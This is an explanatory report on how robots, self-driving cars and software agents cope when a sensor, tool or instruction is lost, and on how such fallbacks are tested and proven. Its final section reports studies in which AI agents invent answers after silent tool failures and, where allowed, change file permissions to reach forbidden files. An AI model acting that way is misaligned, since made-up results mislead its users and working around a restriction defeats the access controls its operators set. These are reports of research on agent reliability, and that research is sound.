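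A robot can even learn a substitute for the missing cue while it operates. In *Online Learning of Robust Legged Odometry with Minimal Exteroceptive Supervision* (2026), four-legged robots learned to estimate their own movement from their joint and body sensors while vision was reliable, using the visual estimate as the training target. When vision failed, they used the learned estimate instead. This method needs no training beforehand, but the robot must have good vision for long enough to learn the estimate before vision fails.

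### The walking robot that learned to discount its view

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) combined dropout-like training with memory in a four-legged robot called ANYmal. Seeing the ground lets a robot place its feet in advance and walk faster. But tall grass and snow can look like solid obstacles, and reflective surfaces may not show up at all. Earlier robots often avoided this problem by using only *proprioception*, the sensing of their own joints and body movement.

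Training had two stages, both in simulation. First, a "teacher" policy learned by trial and error with information that no real robot has, including the exact shape and friction of the ground. Then a "student" policy learned to copy the teacher's actions using only proprioception and an unreliable map of ground heights. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain, which encouraged it to identify errors in the map.

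The simulator gave the student a map with ordinary errors in 60% of training runs and large offsets in 30%, like those that occur when a real map drifts out of position. In the other 10%, the errors were so large that the map was nearly useless.

The student's recurrent network produces a summary *s* of its recent experience. If *e* is the information from the current height map, the student acts on the belief

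*b* = *g*₁(*s*) + α ⊙ *e*, where α = σ(*g*₂(*s*)).

The functions *g*₁ and *g*₂ are small networks, and σ keeps each value of α between 0 and 1. This makes α a *gate* that passes the map information when it is near 1 and blocks it when it is near 0. The student learned to use the gate, without a programmed rule for closing it, because relying on a bad map led to actions unlike the teacher's. The gate doesn't block the map's influence completely, since the summary *s* also draws on the map.

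The robot could still walk on stairs with its sensors covered. It couldn't prepare for the first step, but it found the step by contact and revised its estimate of the ground. It also completed a 2.2-kilometre hike in the Alps in 78 minutes, about the time recommended for human hikers. The hike shows that the complete system works outdoors, but not how much the gate contributed.

Miki and colleagues point out that the policy doesn't use its own uncertainty to decide how careful to be. A person walking in the dark would probe with a foot first. If the policy can't see a narrow drop ahead, it may walk on as if the ground continued, because the ground usually did in training.

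### What newer walking robots add

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, make the decision to ignore vision explicit. They trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view:

1. The teacher learns with an exact height map. On ordinary terrain, such as slopes and stairs, the software blanks out the map with probability 0.4, so the teacher learns to walk both with and without it.
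2. The student receives depth images instead. It estimates the information that the teacher would have taken from the map, and how far off that estimate is likely to be.
3. The software corrupts the images in bursts of 0.1 to 5 seconds. During a burst it also hides the map from the teacher, so the student copies an action chosen without any view of the terrain.
4. A gate learns to close during these bursts. When it closes, it removes the visual estimate completely, and the robot walks by proprioception.

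The student learns its uncertainty by minimising, for each number it estimates,

½(*d*²e^(−ℓ) + ℓ),

where *d* is its error and ℓ is its uncertainty. For a given error, this is smallest when ℓ = ln *d*², so the student does best by predicting the size of its own errors. In one test, its uncertainty rose as the robot leapt over a gap, even though the camera was working, because the edges of the gap had left the camera's view.

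Wang and colleagues tested the system in simulation with stronger corruption than in training, on five kinds of ordinary terrain. A student whose teacher had never trained without the map failed every run. With a teacher that had, but no gate or uncertainty estimate, the student succeeded in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the terrain. The full system succeeded in 95% to 100%. Most of the benefit came from giving the student a good fallback to copy.

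On the real robot, the testers covered the lens, shone a torch into it, waved a mirror and corrupted the images in software. The robot failed in seven of 180 trials, and five of those failures happened on stairs with motion blur. The software created the blur by mixing each image with earlier ones, so the view was partly out of date. Such a view may be harder to reject than a blank one because it still looks plausible.

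Keeping vision and proprioception apart inside the network also seems to help. In *KiVi* (2025), a legged robot adopted a cautious, stable gait when its camera was covered, while a version that mixed the two more closely sometimes pitched abruptly.

The humanoid policy in *CAP* (2026) uses a network trained to reconstruct clean depth images from corrupted ones, with the help of its memory of earlier images. A second network tracks the body's movements through proprioception, and the policy always receives both networks' outputs. On a real Unitree G1, the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the camera partly covered. With the camera fully covered, it succeeded in all five trials on stairs but in none of the 15 on platforms, gaps and mixed courses.

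Memory can also mislead a robot when its camera stays covered. In one *CAP* test, a robot climbed four stairs blind and then reached flat ground, but its memory still indicated stairs, so it kept lifting its feet too high. Corrupting the memory during training, by blanking it, adding noise or swapping in another simulated robot's memory, reduced the number of unnecessary high steps from two to one. This was a single example, and the same training made little difference to success rates in the main tests.

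### Learning the fallback itself

Most of these robots learn to keep walking. A robot can also learn a separate fallback, such as regaining its balance or stopping safely. Long and colleagues' stopping policy for humanoids is one example.

A policy can learn from dangerous situations only if they are common enough in training. *Learning Failure Prevention Skills for Safe Robot Manipulation* (2023) creates them deliberately so that the robot can practise returning to safety. The reward is 1 − ρ, where ρ is 1 if the robot is at risk and 0 if it isn't. This suits a skill that takes over only in danger, but it would be a poor reward for a whole task because a robot could earn it by doing nothing.

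A system may also have to learn which emergency action to choose. The method in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) learns this along with the normal policy. In two simple simulated navigation tasks, it often reached the goal and never entered an unsafe state, while two competing methods reached the goal less often and were frequently unsafe. But both tasks included a "Shield" action that always kept the system safe, which a car that has lost its cameras in the middle of a junction does not have.

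Emergency actions other than stopping are also worth learning to preserve. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) uses a check for whether a car can still either stop before the area where it might meet other traffic or get out of the junction in time. With this check, the learned driving policies had no collisions in training or evaluation.

#### Rewards for stopping

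A reward for stopping can teach a policy to stop when it has no need to. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1, crashing is worth −100 and stopping is worth *s*. If the chance of a crash is *p*, carrying on is worth

(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 1 − 101*p*,

so the policy learns to stop when *p* exceeds (1 − *s*)/101. If *s* is 0, it stops when the risk is above about 1%. If *s* is 0.5, it stops at half that risk, and if *s* is more than 1, it always stops.

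The reward for resting safely is easy to set too high. If a robot earns 1 for finishing its task and 0.01 for every time step it spends safely at rest, then at 50 steps a second it collects 10 by resting for 20 seconds, ten times what it would earn by finishing. Engineers can avoid this by giving the reward for resting only once. A reward for asking a person needs a penalty for each question, so that the robot doesn't gain by asking repeatedly.

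Another remedy is to penalise standing still. Wang and colleagues' robot loses reward whenever it barely moves after a command to walk forward. This discourages necessary stops as well as needless ones, so a robot trained this way is unlikely to learn to halt at a gap it can't see.

Rewarding a policy for keeping risk low, rather than for stopping, can make it less hesitant. In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), simulated cars approached junctions where they couldn't see all the traffic. A policy whose reward included a measure of risk drove slowly more often and stopped less often than one trained only to avoid collisions. A hand-written policy was very cautious, and failed when its sensors had a range of only 40 metres.

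#### Demonstrations of safe stops

An expert can also demonstrate the fallback, but the expert must lack the same cue as the policy. Suppose a driver can see a traffic light that the policy can't. The driver crosses at 10 metres per second on green and stops on red, and each colour comes up half the time. A policy that learns to minimise its squared error will choose the average, 5 metres per second, which is wrong for both colours. A driver who couldn't see the light either would slow down and check for traffic, and the policy could copy that. This is why Wang and colleagues hide the map from the teacher whenever they corrupt the student's images.

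### Side effects of training on losses

#### Losses that nobody imagined

Training on simulated losses covers only the losses that engineers thought to simulate. Wang and colleagues' gate missed 3% of corrupted steps when the type of corruption had been used in training, but 24% when the corruption was stripes or oval reflections, which had not. According to *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026), an earlier method that reduces a robot's dependence on individual cameras collapses when all of them fail.

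How many inputs are missing matters too. In *MuteBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with missing inputs, one model had trained with at most 40% of its inputs missing. Its AUROC fell from 96% with all inputs to 86% with half missing. Part of that fall was probably unavoidable, since the missing inputs held useful information.

Engineers can simulate more kinds of faults, but they also have to decide on which terrain to simulate them. Wang and colleagues never blanked out the map on gaps and high platforms, because a robot can't learn to jump a gap it can't see. The policy in *CAP* was trained with only brief total losses of vision on such obstacles. Both choices make training easier, but they give the robot little or no practice at coping without its camera where losing it is most dangerous.

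#### Timid policies

If cue losses are much more common in training than in use, a policy may too often treat normal inputs as faults. Suppose training removes a cue in 20% of examples, and 1% of normal images look exactly like a faulty one. In training, 96% of the images with that appearance are faulty. If the real fault rate is one in 10,000, only about 1% of them are faulty in use, so a policy that learned to slow down for them would nearly always do so needlessly. A reliable mask largely avoids this, because the policy can learn separate actions for real faults and for normal images that look like them.

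Feng and colleagues faced a related problem with their monitor for humanoid robots, so they used random disturbances instead of assuming the worst possible combination. Under that assumption, the robot could have recovered from very few states, and the monitor would have interrupted it constantly.

Wang and colleagues' robot often lost its vision during training. On ordinary terrain, its images were corrupted about a third of the time, assuming the bursts of corruption were evenly spread between the shortest and longest lengths. Even so, its gate closed by mistake in only 0.4% of steps with clear vision, or about one step every five seconds at 50 steps a second.

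#### Neglecting a useful cue

A policy that often trains without a cue may also learn to use it less. *Geometry-Centered 3D Latent World Models for Growing Surfaces* (2025) reports this for a model that predicts how surfaces change in response to control signals. The model depended too heavily on the signals if training never removed them, but could ignore them even when they were correct if training removed them 15–20% of the time. Removing them 10% of the time worked best.

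*AffectVerse* (2026), about a model that recognises emotions from several kinds of input, gives figures for the trade-off. Here they are in percentage points, assuming a common scale, relative to a model trained without dropout and tested with every input:

| Dropout rate | Score with every input | Gap when inputs are missing | Score with inputs missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.12 | −5.12 |
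| 0.15 | −0.57 | About 1.9 | About −2.5 |
| 0.30 | −1.95 | 0.66 | −2.61 |

The highest dropout rate has the smallest gap between the scores with and without missing inputs, but only because its score with every input is lower. With inputs missing, it does no better than the middle rate. Even the middle rate raises the average score only if inputs are missing more than about 18% of the time. If inputs are rarely missing, dropout is worthwhile only if it prevents failures much worse than a slight drop in everyday performance.

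Training a system to cope with a missing cue doesn't always make it perform worse when the cue is present. In *PULSE* (2026), where models recognised daily activities from body sensors, a dropout rate of 30% helped when motion data were missing and did no measurable harm when they were available.

Another remedy is to end training with every input present. Shikada and colleagues reduced their dropout rate to zero over the last fifth of training. With targeted dropout, the policy's dependence on vision rose from 19% to a balanced 37%, but with random dropout it climbed back to 95%. A final stage meant to restore the use of a cue can therefore undo the earlier training unless something else keeps the policy from relying on that cue alone.

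### One robust policy or a separate fallback?

Engineers can train one policy to handle both good and bad inputs, or use the Simplex approach of switching to a separate fallback. In *VB-Com*, Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested both on simulated humanoids. Their switching system has one policy that uses a terrain map and another that walks blind. Two networks predict from proprioception how well each policy would do, and the system switches to the blind policy when the predictions fall. They compared this system with alternatives including a single policy trained on the same map errors as in the test.

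| Policy, with the terrain map fully corrupted | Goals reached | Steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Switching system | 84.8% | 2.6% |
| Blind policy alone | 83.8% | 2.6% |
| Single policy trained on map errors | 80.5% | 3.5% |
| Map policy alone | 48.7% | 6.9% |

The first three success rates are too close to rank, since the switching system's varied by more than six points between repetitions. The switch was more useful when the map was accurate, because the robot then collided in only 1.5% of steps. The switching system did better than the single policy at gaps, where a robot that has missed its footing must react at once, but worse at hurdles. It hadn't trained on the test's errors, which suggests that a separate fallback may cope better with unexpected faults. But it detects a bad map only after the robot's movement is disturbed, which may be too late at a cliff.

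*CAP* reports the opposite result. With heavily corrupted images, its single policy succeeded in 97.6% of simulated runs, compared with 86.3% for a switching version with the same training on corrupted images. On stairs with the camera fully covered, the figures were 93.8% and 85.0%. However, the switching threshold that worked best in preliminary tests was the highest one tried, and at that threshold the system used its blind branch less than 1% of the time. The result is good evidence that a partly damaged view is worth using, but much weaker evidence about a well-designed fallback, because the fallback hardly ever ran.

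A single policy is better when a cue degrades gradually and the system can continue with its remaining inputs. It avoids abrupt changes of control and can use whatever information is left. A separate fallback is better when the cue is indispensable or the fault is unlike anything in training. Engineers can also examine the fallback without understanding the whole policy.

The two approaches can work together. The policy in *CAP* could keep the robot walking with a dirty lens, and a separate policy could stop it if the camera went dark before a gap. The published walking tests wouldn't reward that design, though. In *CAP*'s simulations, a robot that stops safely at the edge runs out of time and counts as a failure, just like one that falls in.

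## How can a fallback be tested and verified?

A fallback may run only a few times a year in any one vehicle, so ordinary operation provides little evidence about whether it works. Engineers can deliberately remove cues, search simulations for the moments when losing a cue does the most harm, or prove that a simple backup controller stays safe under stated assumptions.

### How many trials a claim needs

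If a fallback fails with probability *p* each time it runs, and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 of 1,000 uses, engineers need enough trials that a fallback failing that often would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

That requires 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,740. For any other small failure rate *p*, the required number of trials without a failure is roughly 3/*p*.

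If a car needs a particular fallback once every 5,000 hours of driving, collecting 2,995 uses on the road would take about 15 million hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day would need about ten months, and an update that changed the fallback during that time would weaken the earlier evidence.

Robot experiments are usually far too small for such claims. In tests by Shikada and colleagues, a robot unplugged a socket in all five attempts with unreliable vision, but five successes out of five can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45%, and even ten out of ten can't rule out 26%. Comparisons are just as uncertain. On a real robot arm, Suh and colleagues recorded nine successes in ten trials with the scene camera blacked out and five in ten with it frozen. If the two faults were equally harmful, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

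#### Trials that share a cause

The calculation fails if the trials can all succeed or fail for the same reason. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the San Francisco blackout, but all on one day in one city. If their software had a defect that appeared only in heavy rain, 7,000 crossings in dry weather would not expose it.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials. If *n* trials come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, the effective number is

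*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

For example, if trials on the same evening have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 trials spread over 30 evenings count as only about 275 independent ones. If none fails, they support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 90, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent trials would support.

Simulated trials can also share causes, such as a random seed. Mahato and Ren used one seed for all their runs and caution that their success rates describe those runs, not the model's average performance.

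### Removing a cue on purpose

Fault injection means testing a system by deliberately removing or corrupting its inputs. A test of a fallback has six steps:

1. Choose a cue that the policy needs, such as the view of a traffic light.
2. Choose the moment of the loss, preferably by what the machine is doing and not by the clock.
3. Choose the kind of loss. A blank image, a frozen image and a false reading need separate tests.
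4. Choose how severe the loss is and how long it lasts.
5. Run the same situation with and without the fault.
6. Score how long the system took to detect the loss, which response it chose and where it ended up.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) records the type, activation condition, duration, severity and expected hazard of each injected fault. Stating the hazard in advance makes it harder to choose a flattering measure of success afterwards.

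*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit that can save testers work. It has 94 ready-made fault routines for cameras, lidar and radar, each with four levels of severity. It labels every faulty frame, so testers can measure exactly how late a detector raised its alarm. The published examples use recorded drives, which are suitable for testing a detector but not a fallback, because the recorded car can't respond to the fault.

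The effect of losing a cue can depend heavily on when it happens. Suh and colleagues froze the wrist camera of a simulated robot running π0.5. The robot never succeeded when the camera froze at the start of an episode, but it succeeded 69.3% of the time when the camera froze after the gripper had closed. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a simulated car coped with a delayed accelerator pedal reading during the first 120 seconds of a drive, but the same fault caused unacceptable changes in engine speed later on.

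The comparison run in step 5 shows whether the fault caused the failure. Jiang and colleagues first recorded how long a robot took to finish each simulated task with every camera working. They then restarted the task from the same state and random seed, and removed one group of cameras 30%, 45% or 60% of the way through the recorded time. They excluded scenes the robot couldn't complete with every camera working.

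Of 900 scenes, GR00T completed 405 with every camera working. The table shows how many of its successes survived on pick-and-place tasks, before and after Jiang and colleagues trained it for missing cameras and added their method for predicting lost views:

| Cameras lost | Original, lost at 30% | Original, lost at 60% | Improved, lost at 30% | Improved, lost at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 16.3% | 34.1% | 42.3% | 67.3% |
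| Scene | 16.5% | 42.4% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| All | 0% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 16.6% |

The benchmark tests only part of a fallback. It signals to the policy that a camera is missing, so the policy doesn't have to detect the loss. It also gives no credit for a safe stop, and neither do the simulated walking tests in *CAP*.

A score should cover physical harm as well as task success. Suh and colleagues found that sustained force exceeded 100 newtons in no episodes when π0.5's wrist camera was black from the start, but in 36% of episodes when the camera was frozen. They also tried two remedies, including training with blacked-out cameras. Both raised task success in some conditions, but in others they increased unintended contact or disturbed nearby objects.

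A test should also score detection time separately, because a system can reach a good end state by luck. In the earlier example of vanished lane markings, the car had about 1.3 seconds before it had to brake. If it took two seconds to detect the loss and a slight bend in the road happened to keep it in its lane, a test that scored only the end state would still pass it.

### What driving tests have found

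*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had right of way. In about half the runs, software could distort the information that reached the car's controller, which roughly tripled the odds of a collision. Hiding a vehicle from the controller multiplied the odds by 5.2. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A crossing vehicle at its top speed of 54 km/h travels almost 9 metres in 0.58 seconds.

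These results are credible partly because collisions became more common as faults did. At a fault probability of 1%, the odds of a collision were no higher than normal, but at 50% they were 8.5 times higher. The study's other main result is less convincing. The smallest distance between vehicles fell by an average of 1.62 metres even at a fault probability of 1%, although in half the conditions at that setting only about one run in 100 contained a fault. Something else about the runs with the fault software switched on may therefore have reduced the distance. The study also covered only one junction and didn't count it as a collision when a car halted there indefinitely.

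In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Baidu's Apollo driving software. They ran 100 simulated scenarios per fault and counted a safety violation only if the car drove the same scenario safely without the fault. Turning the lidar slightly out of position caused 95 violations on average, compared with 0.6 for a similar shift of the camera. A cracked camera lens caused about 34, and mist on the lens caused hardly any.

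Bright light was especially harmful because it overwhelmed both the camera and the lidar, so neither could make up for the other. A colour fault produced wrong cues that a self-test might miss. The car identified a green light as red and stopped when the camera image turned slightly red, and it identified a yellow light as green and drove through when the image turned yellowish.

Tian and colleagues counted blocking other traffic as a violation, which many tests don't. But they also counted failing to reach the destination, so their totals measure how well Apollo keeps driving rather than how well it falls back. A car that noticed its lidar was out of position and parked safely would count as a failure.

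### Searching for the worst moment

Suppose a car approaching a junction at 15 metres per second loses sight of the traffic light, takes half a second to react, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It stops after about 35.6 metres. If the junction is 25 metres across, the car's front end stops inside it when the light vanishes while the car is between 10.6 and 35.6 metres from the line. That dangerous stretch is a twelfth of a 300-metre approach, so a tester who tried 20 random points along the approach would have about an 18% chance of missing it.

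A search uses each result to choose the next test. The software scores how close each run came to failure, then removes the cue at moments near those that gave the worst scores. This works only if the score distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable stop. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) started from near misses and found that tiny changes turned many of them into failures.

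Testers can also keep the timing of a fault constant and increase its severity. In *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), a simulated racing car travelling at 270 km/h loses all its satellite and optical sensor readings just as it begins to overtake. The tester can make the fault worse until the car crashes.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested commercial software for driverless trucks. In each simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while errors distorted the truck's estimate of where that vehicle was. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. Warner and colleagues then compared two search methods:

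- *Adaptive stress testing*: a program learns by trial and error to choose errors that cause crashes, with a reward for choosing likely ones. After 1,000 training runs, it caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 further runs.
- *Diffusion-based sampling*: a generative model learns from the most dangerous runs and proposes new errors like theirs. It caused nine crashes in 300 runs, but with much more likely errors and in more varied ways.

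The 94.6% measures the search's performance rather than the truck's, because the program chose errors that would seldom occur together by chance. Four of the nine crashes that the sampling method found had become physically unavoidable by the end, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the truck's planning. They also found that the errors just before a crash mattered most. Their method distorted a cue without removing it, but a similar search could choose when a camera fails.

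A search can find a failure without showing how common it is. Engineers can estimate the rate of a rare failure by splitting it into stages. If one run in ten comes within 10 metres of another vehicle, one in ten of those within 5 metres, one in ten of those within 2 metres, and one in ten of those crashes, the crash rate is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate takes 4,000 runs. Purely random testing would probably produce no crash in that many runs. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, practitioners reported that they already use similar techniques, but that these work poorly when a scenario has many variables.

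#### When simulated results count

A simulated failure is useful evidence if it also happens on a real machine. Tian and colleagues tested a real car by covering its camera lens with paper, scattering confetti on the lens, moving the lidar and shining a bright torch at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. Of the simulated violations they sampled, about 60% recurred with a covered or dirty lens, about 80% with a displaced or tilted lidar, and 92% with strong light.

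However, the experiment re-ran only scenarios in which the simulated car had failed. It therefore shows how many simulated failures were real, but not how many real failures the simulation missed. To claim that a fallback is safe, testers would also have to re-run simulated successes.

The computer also matters, because its delays can make a fallback late. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the driving software on the kind of computer a car would carry, while a simulator supplies the camera images. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used this method to drop camera frames at random. The car completed 97.1% of overtaking manoeuvres with 1% of frames missing, but only 54.6% with 10% missing. When a language model wrote the tests instead of a person, the car completed 62.3% with 10% missing. The automated tests showed the same trend but made the worst case look milder.

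The simulated errors must also resemble real ones. Warner and colleagues simulated the largest errors that a specification would allow, so they didn't have to measure a particular sensor. A sensor that meets the specification should then perform at least as well as the simulated one. But the result doesn't apply to a complete loss of signal unless the specification covers that case.

### What a proof can establish

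A mathematical proof can cover every situation that meets its assumptions, while tests cover only the situations that someone runs. Such a proof is feasible for a simple backup controller and its switch, even if nobody understands the policy they protect.

Take a car at distance *d* from a stationary obstacle, travelling at speed *v*. The backup controller brakes at *a*, the normal policy can accelerate by at most *c*, and the switch checks every *T* seconds. It lets the normal policy continue only if

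*d* − (*vT* + ½*cT*²) ≥ (*v* + *cT*)²/(2*a*).

The left side is the least distance that can remain at the next check, and the right side is the greatest distance the car could then need to stop. If the condition holds, the car will still have enough room to stop at the next check, whatever the policy does in between. If it doesn't hold, the backup controller brakes at once, and the previous check guarantees that the car has enough room to stop. A car that starts with enough room therefore never hits the obstacle.

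At 20 metres per second, the switch must act once the distance falls below about 42.8 metres, assuming braking of 5 metres per second squared, acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared and ten checks a second.

The proof assumes that the brakes deliver their full force, that the obstacle stays still, that the checks run on time and that the readings are correct. Engineers can allow for a small error. If the distance reading may be up to 1 metre too long, they add 1 metre to the limit. But if the camera freezes when the obstacle is 60 metres away, the reading stays at 60 as the car approaches, so every check passes and the car drives into the obstacle. The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes the reading is current.

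Engineers can write a new proof whose assumptions still hold after the cue is lost. For example, the car could take its last trusted distance to the obstacle and subtract how far it has travelled since, as measured by its wheel sensors. This proof needs no new camera images, but it relies on those sensors and on detecting that the camera has frozen. If the obstacle might be another vehicle approaching at 15 metres per second, the car must also subtract 15 metres for every second since the last good image.

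A learned safety rule has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. Cao and colleagues monitor barrier certificates, which put an upper bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state when the policy responds to the machine's actual state. If a camera freezes, the policy responds to an old state, and the certificate doesn't cover the resulting motion. Cao and colleagues give the example of a drone trained for a warehouse whose floor plan later changes. They note that correcting a learned certificate whenever someone finds a counterexample can't guarantee that it holds everywhere.

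### Testing a whole fleet

A test with a single car can't show whether a fleet's remote helpers can keep up when many cars lose the same cue at once. In the earlier queue example, 20 helpers each answered one request every 30 seconds. If ten cars ask at once, each gets an answer in 30 seconds, but if 400 ask, the last waits ten minutes. At the dark junction described earlier, asking was better than stopping only if the answer came within 100 seconds. Each helper can finish three requests in that time, so the 20 can handle up to 60 simultaneous requests. A test with ten cars wouldn't reveal this limit. If the same power cut disconnected half the helpers, the limit would fall to 30.

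A fleet-level test should remove the cue from many vehicles at once and reduce the number of available helpers. It should record the longest wait, how many vehicles are stopped at the same time, whether they block an emergency route and how long the fleet takes to recover. A company could see how its remote staff work under pressure, without blocking any streets, by having them respond to simulated cars.

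Published driving tests generally don't cover mass outages across a fleet. Tian, Nascimento, Warner and their colleagues each studied one automated vehicle at a time, and neither test in the draft ISO standard involves a fleet. Operators may test for mass outages privately, but outsiders can't judge those tests without seeing them.

*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) comes closer by simulating robots that depend on a limited number of hospital workers. Some scenarios cut the roster of staff who move items around the hospital to 53 or 44, or raise demand by up to 20%. Another restricts the robots to night shifts with only eight or four such workers. These simulations test a shortage of helpers, but they use two robots and don't include a case where both lose the same cue at once.

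Even a good fleet test covers few independent events. The 829 Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout all went through the same outage, so they count as one trial of how the fleet handles an outage. A company would need 59 separate outages without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one outage in 20 overwhelms the helpers, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation.

### Which claims each method supports

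| Method | Claim it can support | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Record of real use | The fallback fails less often than a stated rate | Enough independent uses of the same version |
| Fault injection | The system detects particular losses in time and ends up safe | Injected faults that resemble real ones |
| Simulation search | A particular failure is possible | The failure recurring on a real machine |
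| Formal proof | The backup controller keeps the machine within its limits | Every assumption about sensors, brakes and surroundings holding |
| Fleet-level test | The fleet and its helpers can handle a given number of simultaneous losses | Realistic staffing, traffic and shared faults |

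## What do software agents do when a tool, a file or an instruction disappears?

Software agents usually notice a problem when a tool returns an error message, but when it returns old, incomplete or empty data without an error, they often treat the data as sound and give a confident wrong answer. An instruction can also vanish without any sign if the software running the agent drops it while shortening a long conversation.

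A withdrawn tool is an absent cue, and old data from a web service is a stale one. An empty search result is harder to classify, because it may mean that no records exist or that the search failed. For example, if an agent has to close the accounts of customers who haven't ordered anything for a year, a failed order search that returns an empty list would make every customer look inactive. A dropped instruction is also an absent cue, but a timer can't detect the loss because the agent doesn't expect the instruction to arrive again.

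### Why a silent failure is worse than an error message

An error message shows an agent that it lacks the data, whereas a silent failure has to be inferred from the data itself. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured the difference by running six models on 24 multi-step tasks and injecting at most one fault per run. An AI judge then read the agent's response without being told whether a fault had occurred. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections may have been coincidence.

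Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a model to call a tool that never returned a usable answer. They counted a response as dishonest if the model presented a value the data couldn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, when prompted to base its answer on what the tool returned. Each row covers 86 questions, except the first, which combines two kinds of error.

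| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error or a timeout | 0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Cut-off results did little harm here because the value was obviously missing. They did the most harm in the tests in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), where what remained looked complete. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

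Kaynar and colleagues also varied what the tool returned while keeping the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, about 20% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

Larger models may not quickly solve the problem of recovering from tool failures. *When Tools Fail* (2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark in which recovery rates were 37% lower after silent failures than after explicit errors. As models grew, their ability to recover from faults improved 3.66 times more slowly than their performance on ordinary tasks.

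### How agents respond to a fault

An agent can retry, find a legitimate substitute, report the problem, invent the missing result or work around a restriction. Kaynar and colleagues gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server. Each task had an alternative route to the right answer. The table shows selected faults from 2,100 runs.

| Fault | Right answer | Fabricated answer | Honest report or no answer |
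|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| File or record not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of all runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and the much older Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. But DeepSeek-V4's rate was 27.2% in runs with partial data. None of these was among the strongest models of late 2026, which may fabricate answers less often overall.

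Retrying is right when a fault is temporary and repeating the action does no harm, but some models retry too rarely. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that after a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. Agents can also persist too long. In Kraishan's tests, they called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type of fault, though usually with different inputs. Retrying can also be dangerous because a timeout doesn't prove that an action failed, so an agent that repeats a payment after a timeout may pay twice.

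Finding a substitute is harder when the agent loses a whole tool. Agents noticed a missing tool in 91.2% of Kraishan's trials, but only 39.9% of those trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run. The end states of two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time, so noticing the loss often wasn't enough to complete the task.

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents invented results less often when they kept retrying a failed call. When a fault was permanent, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, because they accepted the faulty data immediately and built their answers on it.

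Working around a restriction can look like a successful repair. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions in their experiment. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's success on tasks with forbidden files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count this as recovery, but on a company's computer, someone may have set the permission to keep the agent out.

### Making a failure visible

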